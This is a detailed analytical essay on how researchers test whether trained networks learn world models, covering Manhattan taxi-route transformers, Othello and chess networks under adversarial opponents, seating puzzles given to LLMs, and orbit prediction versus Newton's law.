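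Vafa and colleagues also found that compression got worse as the number of two-way streets at the current intersection increased, but they plotted this relationship only for the network trained on shortest paths, which scored 0.10, and not for the random-walk network, which scored 0.50. An intersection with more exits also spreads the probability over more moves, so more of them may fall close to the cut-off. Together, the two findings favor concentrated failures over evenly scattered ones, but they do not show where the random-walk network's failures are concentrated.

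### The same corner, a more distant goal

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the compression test on the random-walk network while reading the driver's position from its activations. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations placed both histories at the same, correct intersection. The disagreement in the failed pairs arose later, during the continuations.

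They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. With a destination up to 4 moves away, 98% of the pairs passed. The share fell to 70% at 31 to 45 moves and to 17% beyond 60 moves. So the failures are concentrated at long distances, but they don't divide Manhattan into good and bad intersections, because the same 60 intersections passed or failed depending on how far the driver still had to go.

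By itself, this pattern would also fit a fragmented model, because a distant destination is more likely to lie in a different fragment, just as most long trips in the imaginary town cross the river. The evidence against fragments comes from inside the network. A single linear readout, fitted on 80% of the intersections, predicted the latitude and longitude of the others almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.988$, where 1 is perfect). At intersections left out of their training, linear probes were also 89% accurate at identifying the intersection that a legal turn would lead to. Beckmann and colleagues then took a driver one move from the destination and changed the recorded position to another corner that was also one move from the destination but required a different turn. The network's next turn fit the new corner in 93% of cases, compared with 8% for edits toward random intersections.

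The proposed explanation for the failures is crowding. The network represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in its activations, but these directions overlap because they mostly lie in a space of only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, the direction for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may produce a turn that is legal only there. The signal is weakest when the driver has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such moments made up 0.1% of positions in rides like those used for training, but 5.4% in rides like those behind the reconstructed map. In the latter, they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the street network. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so when the network confuses two of them, the turn it produces is often still legal.

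When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides on which the network left the streets fell from 8.5% to 3%. This is good evidence that many of the network's failures happen because it loses track of its position. The stronger signal closed only about a third of the gap to a perfect compression score, so something else also lowers that score.

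A tester can look for compression inside a network too. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons $N_1$ and $N_2$ that become active after two histories leading to the same state:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}.$$

The paper also uses a corresponding measure of distinction, and concludes that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the automaton. High overlap in active neurons is weaker evidence than Beckmann and colleagues' edits, because neurons can be active without affecting the answer.

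### Where to draw the line between legal and illegal

An automaton either accepts a move or rejects it, but a network gives every move some probability above zero, so the tester has to choose a cut-off above which a move counts as accepted. With a cut-off of 0.01, a move that has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other counts as a complete disagreement, although the predictions are nearly the same.

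Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other cut-offs, using smaller samples:

| Cut-off | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

They conclude that every network has an incoherent world model whatever the cut-off. No cut-off helps the network trained on shortest paths. For the random-walk network, they support the conclusion with the two extreme cut-offs, each of which ruins one of the scores. But at a cut-off of 0.0001, that network scores 0.79 on compression, 0.97 on recall and 1.00 on precision. It is hard to call a network with those scores "very far from recovering the true street map", as their introduction does.

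Comparing probabilities directly would avoid the cut-off. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) extends the Myhill–Nerode idea by treating two histories as alike if the model's probabilities for the next symbol match after every continuation. If a match means "within some tolerance", however, the histories may not sort into states, because A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C. Requiring exact equality solves that problem but would put almost every history in a real network in its own state, so a tester has to decide in advance which differences in probability to ignore.

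The exact procedure also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. They reported a compression score of 0.65 with ordinary training, and 0.71 when they also trained the network to make its next internal state predictable from the current one and the next token. The second network completed 95% of rides with three-quarters of its turns replaced at random, and its reconstructed map had only sparse, mostly local errors. Beckmann and colleagues scored the released networks with Vafa and colleagues' original code and got 0.52 and 0.56.

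The original random-walk network also scores 0.52 on that code, although it places the driver at the wrong intersection more often than the smaller network with ordinary training (1.5% of steps compared with 0.6%) and completes fewer rides with detours. Compression closely tracked the rate of illegal moves within a single network as the destination got farther away, but it did not reflect the clear difference in reliability between these two networks.

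### Training data without detours

The shortest-path networks raise a different problem for the tests. In their training data, drivers never take legal turns that lead away from their destination, so a network that predicts well should give such turns a very low probability. But the automaton counts every existing street as legal. The low recall of 0.20 is therefore partly a result of what the network learned about drivers, not of gaps in its knowledge of the streets. The compression test has a similar problem because its histories are random walks, which look nothing like the rides these networks learned from.

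This makes the detour results more informative than the scores. From any corner on a shortest path, the rest of the path is also the shortest path to the destination. A network that used the driver's current corner to choose the next turn would therefore have seen plenty of examples of what to do after a detour. These networks failed after almost any detour, so they probably did not choose turns that way.

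Beckmann and colleagues found some of the reasons inside the network trained on shortest paths. A linear probe could identify the current intersection about 92% of the time, in line with the original result. But editing the encoded position produced the right next turn in only 27% of cases, up from 4% without an edit. In the three random-walk networks, the same edit raised success from almost zero to between 82% and 87%. The shortest-path network also had a "goal compass", an internal record of the direction to the destination. When they set this compass to a new direction, the network headed that way, with a typical error of 26 degrees. A goal compass and an encoded position that only weakly affects turns are more than a network with no world model would have, but they don't amount to maps of separate districts.

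The random-walk network also has a compass, which works separately from its map. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, more than 99% of the network's moves were still legal, but the share of the most distant destinations it reached fell from 94% to 23%. A network can therefore lose most of its ability to navigate while its knowledge of the streets stays intact.

The amount of training data does not explain why random walks worked better. The network trained on noisy shortest paths was the same size as the random-walk network and processed nearly twice as many tokens in total, because it went through its data five times. It still did about as badly as the network trained on exact shortest paths. The random walks added variety, since they passed through each intersection in many different ways and left it by every street.

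Xia and colleagues reported a similar weakness in a small language model trained on spatial descriptions and then on shortest paths through a simulated city. The model found the exact shortest path for 84% of pairs of places whose connecting routes it had not seen. But when they moved the driver onto a different road partway through a route, the model's next choice of road was possible only 12% of the time. It recovered more often at places where drivers in the training data had frequently turned. They concluded that its knowledge of the road network was probably "fragmented and localized".

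The results show that the model's knowledge was uneven, but a coarse estimate of position could explain the failures just as well. A probe could read the driver's position at each step with an average error of 3 kilometers, in a city whose roads were 1 kilometer apart. A model with no better information than that would often choose a road the driver could not reach, even if it had a single consistent map of the city.

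The same pattern appears in board games. Vafa and colleagues applied their scores to the championship and synthetic versions of Othello-GPT.

| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When 10% of the moves were replaced with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the synthetic network completed 97%. The synthetic network's compression score of 0.98 is behavioral evidence that its many local rules feed a single representation, as the search for a second board also suggested.

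The Othello comparison has two limitations. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that at least two of them had reached. Random games rarely reach the same board after the first several moves, so the test mostly covers openings and does not show whether the network would treat two move sequences alike when they lead to the same crowded late board. The championship network was also trained on far fewer games than the network it was compared with, so the comparison, unlike the taxi study, cannot separate the effect of the kind of games from the effect of their number.

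*Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark in which networks predict the complete state of a chess game after every move, supports testing outside familiar play. Networks quickly reached high scores on new games between humans, but their scores on random legal games of the same length still differed, even at larger network sizes.

### Seating puzzles

The same study also tested large language models that were current in 2024, though those results are now mainly of historical interest. The models solved puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Each statement in a puzzle, such as one placing a certain person in seat 1, rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. Vafa and colleagues gave a model two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements open, then asked whether a further statement was consistent with each set.

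GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score, 0.53, and Llama 2 had the lowest, 0.08.

The puzzle score of 0.53 is not comparable to the taxi network's 0.50, because the puzzle test used only five continuations per state instead of 30. If the answers were independent, a score of 0.53 would mean about 88% agreement per statement, and GPT-4's 0.21 would mean about 73%. These models contradicted themselves far more often than the taxi network did. But each answer required several steps of written reasoning, and the models could have made a mistake at any of them. A model that represented the remaining arrangements correctly but made a mistake when checking a statement would fail this test in the same way as one that had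 never represented them.

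## Searching for legal games that make a chess model err

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for a legal game after which a chess network would play an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues instead tested histories drawn at random, and they needed a cut-off to decide which moves a network accepts. Balogh and Jelasity need no cut-off because they look only at the move the network would play.

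The property they test is *soundness*, which means never producing an illegal continuation after any legal history. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal continuations of a history $s$, and $m(s)$ the network's chosen move. The network is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing.$$

A sound network only has to produce one legal move after each history, which is a much weaker requirement than recovering every legal continuation. For example, if all streets in the two-district town are two-way, a rule that always reverses the driver's last turn never produces an illegal turn once the ride is under way, even though it uses no map.

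### What a learner can get from examples

Balogh and Jelasity settle for soundness because of two theorems. In 1967 Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only legal strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and must guess the language after each one. He proved that no method eventually settles on the right answer for every language that a finite automaton can produce.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use sets of whole numbers to explain the difficulty. In a simplified version, the hidden set is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all those from some starting point upward. A teacher lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up". The learner must eventually guess this, because otherwise it would fail when that was the right answer. The teacher then adds −1 and keeps counting upward until the learner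 guesses "everything from −1 up", then adds −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the teacher lists every whole number, so the hidden set is all whole numbers, but the learner guesses wrong infinitely many times.

Producing new members of the hidden set is easy, however, because any number higher than those listed so far will do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any list of infinite candidate languages, even an endless list, there is a method that after some point produces only new, valid strings. But the learner may never detect that it has reached that point, and it may produce only a narrow part of the language.

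Balogh and Jelasity write that a model identical to the true rules is "theoretically impossible to learn from samples". That overstates Gold's theorem, which shows that no single method can learn every language in certain families. A method that favored rules like those of chess could still learn chess exactly.

The positive theorem doesn't guarantee soundness after a fixed amount of training either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages. Both contain every string that begins with *a*, but one contains only the odd-length strings that begin with *b*, and the other only the even-length ones. A learner that sees only examples beginning with *a* cannot tell which lengths are allowed for strings that begin with *b*, no matter how many examples it sees. In the same way, rides within Oldtown do not reveal the streets of Newtown. Legal examples can also leave a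 learner with rules that are too loose. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how a learner that adopts the first candidate fitting its examples can get stuck on a language that contains the true one plus extra strings, since no legal example will contradict it.

### Twenty-four networks and five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on lists of chess moves such as "e2e4", which gives a piece's starting and destination squares. They used six collections of games: 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

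They trained four networks on each collection. The first learned to predict the next move, as is standard. The second learned to predict all the legal moves. Its target gave equal probability to every square holding a piece that could move, and then to every square the chosen piece could reach. At the start of a game, eight pawns and two knights can move, so each of their squares gets 10%. This addresses the problem with the taxi networks trained on shortest paths, whose training data left out legal but wasteful turns. For the other two networks, they used the same two targets but also trained a linear probe to read the board, adjusting the network and the probe together.

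Each network then played Black against five computer opponents, which made only legal moves. Every test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's own training games. An opponent succeeded if the network made an illegal move or declared the game over too early.

The strongest opponent searches for illegal replies. For every legal move $a$ that White could play after the history $s$, it finds the illegal reply $b$ to which the network $M$ gives the highest probability:

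$$f(a) = \max_{b \,\notin\, W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

It then plays the move with the highest $f$. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the network's most likely illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2%, 9% and 30%. The opponent plays the third move. If some legal reply has a probability of 45%, the network plays it and the game continues. On the next turn, the search may find a move after which an illegal reply has a probability of 40% and no legal reply has more than 35%, so the network plays the illegal move.

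The other opponents play random moves, the move to which the network gives the lowest probability (as in the harshest taxi detours), the move that most increases the probe's error, or the legal move to which the network gives the highest probability.

### Familiar and unfamiliar openings

The networks trained on the three largest collections (10 million random games, Stockfish and Lichess) chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on games they had not seen, but none of the 24 networks was sound. The table gives the share of games in which each opponent succeeded.

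| Opponent | 10 million random games, ordinary training | 10 million random games, all legal moves | Lichess, ordinary training | Same Lichess network after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for illegal replies | 97% | 99% | 39% | 86% |
| Random moves | 67% | 87% | 11% | 50% |
| Network's least likely move | 52% | 90% | 7% | 37% |
| Highest probe error | 54% | 81% | 6% | 25% |
| Network's own favorite | 17% | 90% | 29% | 35% |

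The Lichess network looks much better than the others until the opening is unfamiliar. The search succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random opening moves and in 79% after 40. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good play gives high probability to only a few moves, which keep the game close to positions it has seen, and that a random opening removes this protection.

Some of the Lichess network's errors can be explained by how its training games ended rather than by a failure to learn the rules. In 70% of those games, a player resigned, agreed to a draw or ran out of time before the rules ended the game, so predicting that a losing player will resign can be a good prediction. When the opponent played the moves the network ranked highest, the network declared the game over too early in 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%. Early endings in the training data can't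 explain the same error in the network trained on 10 million random games, because none of those games ended early. Yet half of that network's games against the search ended with this error.

A random opening may also change the network's estimate of the players' skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million Lichess games. Starting games with 20 random moves cut one network's win rate against a weak version of Stockfish from 70% to 17%. Adding a vector associated with high skill to the network's activations raised it to 43%, and Karvonen suggests that the network had been predicting the moves of weak players. That could explain bad moves after a random opening, but not illegal ones, since weak players' recorded games contain only legal moves.

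Illegal moves could come from losing track of the board or from misapplying the rules to it. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) removed the need for tracking by giving a larger network the current board instead of the list of moves. The network chose a legal move every time on ordinary positions, 96% to 99.6% of the time on most kinds of unfamiliar positions, and 90% of the time on boards with up to 15 white knights. So a chess network can apply most of the rules to positions unlike any it has seen, which makes losing track of the board a plausible cause of many of the other networks' failures. The comparison is loose, though, because no opponent was searching for this network's mistakes. Even a network that chose a legal move 97% of the time would have about a 60% chance of making at least one illegal move in 30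 ($1 - 0.97^{30} \approx 0.60$).

Balogh and Jelasity's networks rarely made illegal moves as basic as moving a bishop like a rook. More often they tried to move a piece that could not move at that moment, for instance because it could not block a check, or broke a more complex rule, such as the one against moving a king next to the other king. Networks trained on random games erred mostly with the king. Whether a king may move to a square depends on every enemy piece that could attack that square, so a small mistake elsewhere in the network's representation of the board could cause an illegal king move.

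### Failure after move 150

Many networks, especially those trained on large collections with all legal moves as the target, became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the longest length in training. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these networks do not use an abstract board that is independent of game length.

A less damaging explanation is that a network could track the board well but receive unusable input after move 150. These networks follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond its longest games. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with 24 networks of the LLaMA design, which encodes position by rotating activations instead. These networks made more errors before move 150, but some could still make legal moves after it. Balogh and Jelasity suspect the different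 encoding is the reason.

The sudden failure also makes the success rates misleading. Random moves made the ordinary Lichess network err in 11% of games and the one trained on all legal moves in 91%. But after the opening, the second network's games lasted 132 moves on average, compared with 50 for the first. Many of the second network's failures therefore probably came near or beyond the limit, whereas the first may have checkmated its random opponent long before reaching it. A cluster of failures at one length is weaker evidence against a world model than a smaller number spread over ordinary positions.

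Random games tend to run longer than human ones, so it is easy to confuse the effects of length and unfamiliarity. *Chess-World-Model* separates them by testing models on random games both at full length and cut to the lengths of human games. The full-length games exposed further failures, enough in some cases to change which type of network did better.

### Whether the board affects the move

Balogh and Jelasity also used their probes to test whether the board affects the choice of move. A linear probe read 97% of squares correctly in the ordinary Lichess network, but they conclude that the boards their probes recover have no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

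One reason is that attacking through the probe worked badly. The opponent that tried to maximize the probe's error misled the probe, but it forced illegal moves from the Lichess network less often than random moves did. When this opponent forced illegal moves from the networks trained on the three largest collections, only 2% to 19% of those moves were legal on the probe's board. So the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule out the network's move.

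They also compared two gradients at the network's last layer. One, $g_{NT}$, is the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the penalty for the next-token prediction. The other, $g_B$, does the same for the probe's penalty. The cosine distance between them is

$$1 - \frac{g_{NT} \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_{NT} \rVert \, \lVert g_B \rVert},$$

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so small changes that affect the board readout most tend to have little effect on the prediction. An average near 1 could also hide cases in which the gradients point in similar directions and others in which they point in opposite ones.

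The result of training the probe and the network together is harder to dismiss, because the networks still made illegal moves when the probe could read an almost perfect board from the last layer. In the networks trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 96% of squares to nearly 100%, but the search for illegal replies succeeded in 98% of games, compared with 97% without joint training.

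But all of these tests read only the last layer, whose activations the network turns directly into probabilities for the next token. If the network used the board in its middle layers to work out legal moves, the copy in the last layer could be an unused leftover. Editing or misreading that copy would then be weak evidence of how the network had chosen its move. In Karvonen's two networks, probes read the board best at layer 6 of 8 and around layer 12 of 16. Chawla and colleagues could translate activations from ordinary Othello to its scrambled copy at every layer except the last.

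Karvonen also edited the network's internal board by deleting a piece that the network was about to move. The share of its moves that were legal without that piece rose from 41% to 92%. Much of the gain may come from the network no longer moving the deleted piece, so this is weaker evidence than the successful edits of Othello-GPT's board, but it still suggests that a chess network's board can affect its moves. Balogh and Jelasity's results show that a network can play illegal moves even when the board can be read from its last layer, but they do not show that the earlier layers do not use the board. One could test this by correcting the board in the middle layers just before a forced illegal move and checking whether the network then plays a legal one.

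### What an illegal move refutes

A single illegal move proves that a network does not follow the rules perfectly, but not that it has no model. A network with a good map of Oldtown and none of Newtown would also fail. A failed search doesn't prove that the model is sound either, because a better search might succeed. When Balogh and Jelasity changed their search to add up the probabilities of all illegal replies, its success rate against the ordinary Lichess network rose from 39% to 48%.

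Soundness also concerns legality, not whether the network's answers fit together. The town's network with two conflicting maps sends drivers bound for Oldtown south along the riverbank. Each turn is legal until the driver reaches the southern edge of Newtown, where another turn south would leave the grid. An opponent choosing the detours would take the driver there and defeat the network nearly every time. It would defeat the network that only stores routes about as often, so its success rate could not distinguish a fragmented world model from an absent one. The locations of the failures could distinguish them, because the conflicting maps would fail only on trips back across the river.

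Balogh and Jelasity believe that their search finds "gaps in the model's knowledge" rather than isolated errors, because it also worked when the network sampled randomly from its four most likely tokens. With this sampling, the search's success rate against the ordinary Lichess network rose from 39% to 65%. But the success rate of an opponent that plays the moves the network ranks highest rose even more, from 29% to 62%. Most of the search's increase therefore probably comes from sampling less likely moves, so the result is weak evidence for gaps.

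Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, propose a graded measure instead of pass or fail. A network $(\epsilon, \delta)$-matches an automaton if its predictions differ by at most $\epsilon$ after two histories that lead to the same state, and by at least $\delta$ after two that lead to different states. The second difference counts only the probability given to continuations that the automaton treats differently. A small $\epsilon$ corresponds to good compression and a large $\delta$ to good distinction. Because the definition covers all histories, one bad pair can determine $\epsilon$ for the whole network, so a tester looking for clusters would need to calculate it separately for different kinds of history. For the chess networks, $\epsilon$ might be small when both histories are under 150 moves and much larger when only one is, even though both lead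 to the same board.

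## Teaching a trained network a new task to see what it carries over

Suppose a driver in the two-district town follows a route to a corner and finds a mailbox there. A driver with a map will expect to find the same mailbox by any other route to that corner, while someone who has only memorized routes has no reason to. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test for networks on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They *fine-tune* a trained network, continuing its training on a small set of examples of a new task, and look at how it answers other cases.

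A few examples always fit many rules, so the network's answers to other cases reveal its *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a learner tends to infer from few examples. A network that uses a world model should favor rules that depend only on the state. The tester has to know which histories lead to the same state, but doesn't have to guess how the network represents that state. The first probes of Othello-GPT relied on a wrong guess, that the network represents pieces as black and white rather than as "mine" and "yours".

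### A line of five positions

The simplest domain in the study is a line of positions numbered 1 to 5. A history is a list of moves (left, right or stay) starting from position 1. Moving left is illegal at position 1, and moving right is illegal at position 5. The histories "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both end at position 3.

To create a new task, Vafa and colleagues flip a coin for each position and give every history that ends there the result as its label. Positions 1 to 5 might get the labels 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labeled histories and record its answers for other histories, then repeat this with a fresh copy for each of 100 tasks. Let $m_D(x)$ be the answer to history $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the position where $x$ ends. The two scores, averaged over tasks and pairs of histories, are

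$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

They resemble compression and distinction, but concern newly learned answers instead of legal continuations.

A network that generalizes by position always gives the same answer to the two histories that end at position 3, so its first score is 1. Its second score is only 0.5, because two coin flips match half of the time. The researchers therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For coin-flip labels, that means doubling the first score and subtracting 1, and doubling the second. Four ways of generalizing would then score as follows, if all five positions are equally common:

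| How the network generalizes | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1 | 1 |
| Same answer for every history | 1 | 0 |
| Random answer for every history | 0 | 1 |
| By which moves are legal | 1 | 0.70 |

The last network treats positions 2, 3 and 4 as one place because all three moves are legal at each. It therefore merges three of the ten pairs of positions.

Actual networks did well on lines of two or three positions and worse on longer ones. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that carries a memory forward from one item to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Vafa and colleagues contrast these results with the networks' predictions of the next move, which were legal 100% of the time. But staying put is legal everywhere, so a network could score 100% by always predicting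 "stay".

The test can also miss fragments. A network might keep one record of position for drivers who started in Oldtown and a separate one for drivers who started in Newtown. If the labeled rides include both kinds, fine-tuning can attach each label to both records, and the network passes. To expose the split, a tester would have to label only rides that started in Oldtown, then test the network on rides from Newtown that end at the same corners. Vafa and colleagues drew their labeled histories at random from the whole pool, which suits a test for one postulated model but wouldn't show whether the network has two separate ones.

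### What Othello networks carry over

In Othello, the state is the board. Random games seldom reach the same board unless they consist of the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognizing reordered move lists. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of one another, so the test covers only a small part of early play. They compared networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random parameters and were trained only on the labels.

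| Network | Respecting state: untrained | Respecting state: trained | Distinguishing state: untrained | Distinguishing state: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a state forward. Random answers score high on distinguishing state, so the high scores in the untrained column don't indicate skill. The transformer's top prediction was a legal Othello move 99.9% of the time, yet learning the game did not help it treat identical boards alike and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

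The transformer did carry something over from Othello. Vafa and colleagues also taught the networks three ordinary tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which color has more discs. On that task, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Training on Othello improved all five network designs on all three tasks.

The paper compares performance on these tasks with a ratio, the score for respecting state divided by one minus the score for distinguishing it. In the published scores, a higher ratio went with *worse* performance, but the paper reports that networks with better inductive bias scores did better. It cites correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 without their sign, and recalculating them from the published scores gives correlations of the same size. The reversed relationship is largely due to the untrained simple recurrent network, which was among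 the worst at the new tasks but had a ratio of about 23 because its answers were nearly random. No other network's ratio exceeded 5. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to what a network will learn easily.

The scores also depend on how many labels the tester provides. With 10 labels instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. So a pair of scores is hard to interpret without a baseline measured in the same way.

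### Wrong boards that permit the right moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks, which had not generalized by board, grouped boards by their legal next moves, since that is all a network needs to predict the next move. They fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the whole board after a list of moves. The network often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

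This suggests a coarse world model rather than none. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on the colors of whole lines of discs, so we would not expect a network that did not track the board to get those lines right while making mistakes elsewhere. But on any given turn, some discs do not affect which moves are legal, so a board with errors in random places would sometimes permit the right moves too. A useful control would flip the same number of discs at random and count how often the legal moves stay the same.

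The researchers also split the score for distinguishing state into two parts. The trained transformer scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. All five designs scored lower on the second part, both in Othello and on the line. If the networks had grouped boards only by legal moves, the second score would have been 0, so they must also have distinguished many boards with the same legal moves.

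The gap could also arise because the network sometimes confuses neighboring positions. This is easiest to see on the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves but are also close together. Pairs within that group are 1.3 steps apart on average, and all other pairs are 2.3 steps apart. A network that made this mistake would show the same gap without grouping anything by legal moves.

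In any case, the Othello networks must retain more than which moves are currently legal. "Left, left" is legal from positions 3 and 4 but not from position 2, so someone who knew only that the current position was in the middle group could not say which group a step left would lead to. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* sets two requirements for a faithful model. The model's prediction of its next internal state must match the state it reaches when the move happens, and no two states of the world may share one internal state. A coarse model doesn't meet the second requirement but must still meet the first, as the row of eight places does in the imaginary town. Groups based on legal moves fail both, and a network that kept only those groups would soon fail to predict which moves were legal.

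A bias toward legal moves can also exist alongside a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues sorted Manhattan's intersections into 104 groups with the same legal turns. In the random-walk taxi network, the internal direction for an intersection was closest to the average of its own group in 91% of cases. Yet they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. During training, a smaller network seemed to group intersections by legal turns first and separate them later. If such a network were taught a new fact about a few intersections, it would probably apply the fact to other intersections with the same legal turns, and would look as if it had only a coarse map.

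The way networks learn helps explain the bias. According to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, a network gets a direct training signal to represent a disc that affects the next legal moves, because doing so improves the next prediction. For a disc that doesn't matter yet, the network gets only indirect signals, from later predictions that use the current activations and from parameters shared across all turns. In an Othello network, probes read the second kind of disc less well, but the indirect signals were enough for the network to learn about it.

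### Planets without gravity

The best-known experiment in the study concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also applies to much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has got as far as Newton.

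They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, 20 billion tokens in all. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so simply repeating the last position gives 99.8% less squared error than always guessing the average position in the orbit. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

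The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers from the two most similar labeled points. This "oracle" predicted the forces well.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They described its answers using *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems, and called each sample a galaxy.

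| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2 r}\,\big(1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\big)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of the laws is Newton's, and three do not include distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample". That sounds like a fragmented world model with at least five parts.

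### One network and five formulas

However, the researchers drew all five samples at random from the same test set, 1,000 points each, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If the network had used one law for heavy stars and another for light ones, every sample would have contained about the same mixture of both. Local models would make the formula vary with the kind of solar system, but here it varied with which points happened to be sampled.

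The formulas look like failed fits. In the simulation, planets weigh between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the Sun. If $m_1$ is in solar masses, $2.19\,m_1$ is always close to zero, so the formula for the second sample is nearly constant. In the third and fourth, $1/m_1$ runs from a thousand to ten million, so tiny changes in mass make the sines vary almost randomly. A search that can use sines, cosines and exponentials will return some formula even when no short one fits.

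A replication by Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, supports this reading. They ran symbolic regression on one set of fairly good force predictions, which correlated at 0.91 with the truth. The candidate formulas still looked like different laws, and included $1/(1/r+1.16)$, three nested sines, and a sum of $0.1/r^2$ and a sine term.

The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it can find a simple law when the predictions follow one. This doesn't show that different formulas reflect different laws when the predictions follow no simple law. To look for local models, one would sort the systems in advance, for example by the star's mass, fit a formula to each group, and check whether each formula predicts the network's answers for new systems in its group better than the other groups' formulas do.

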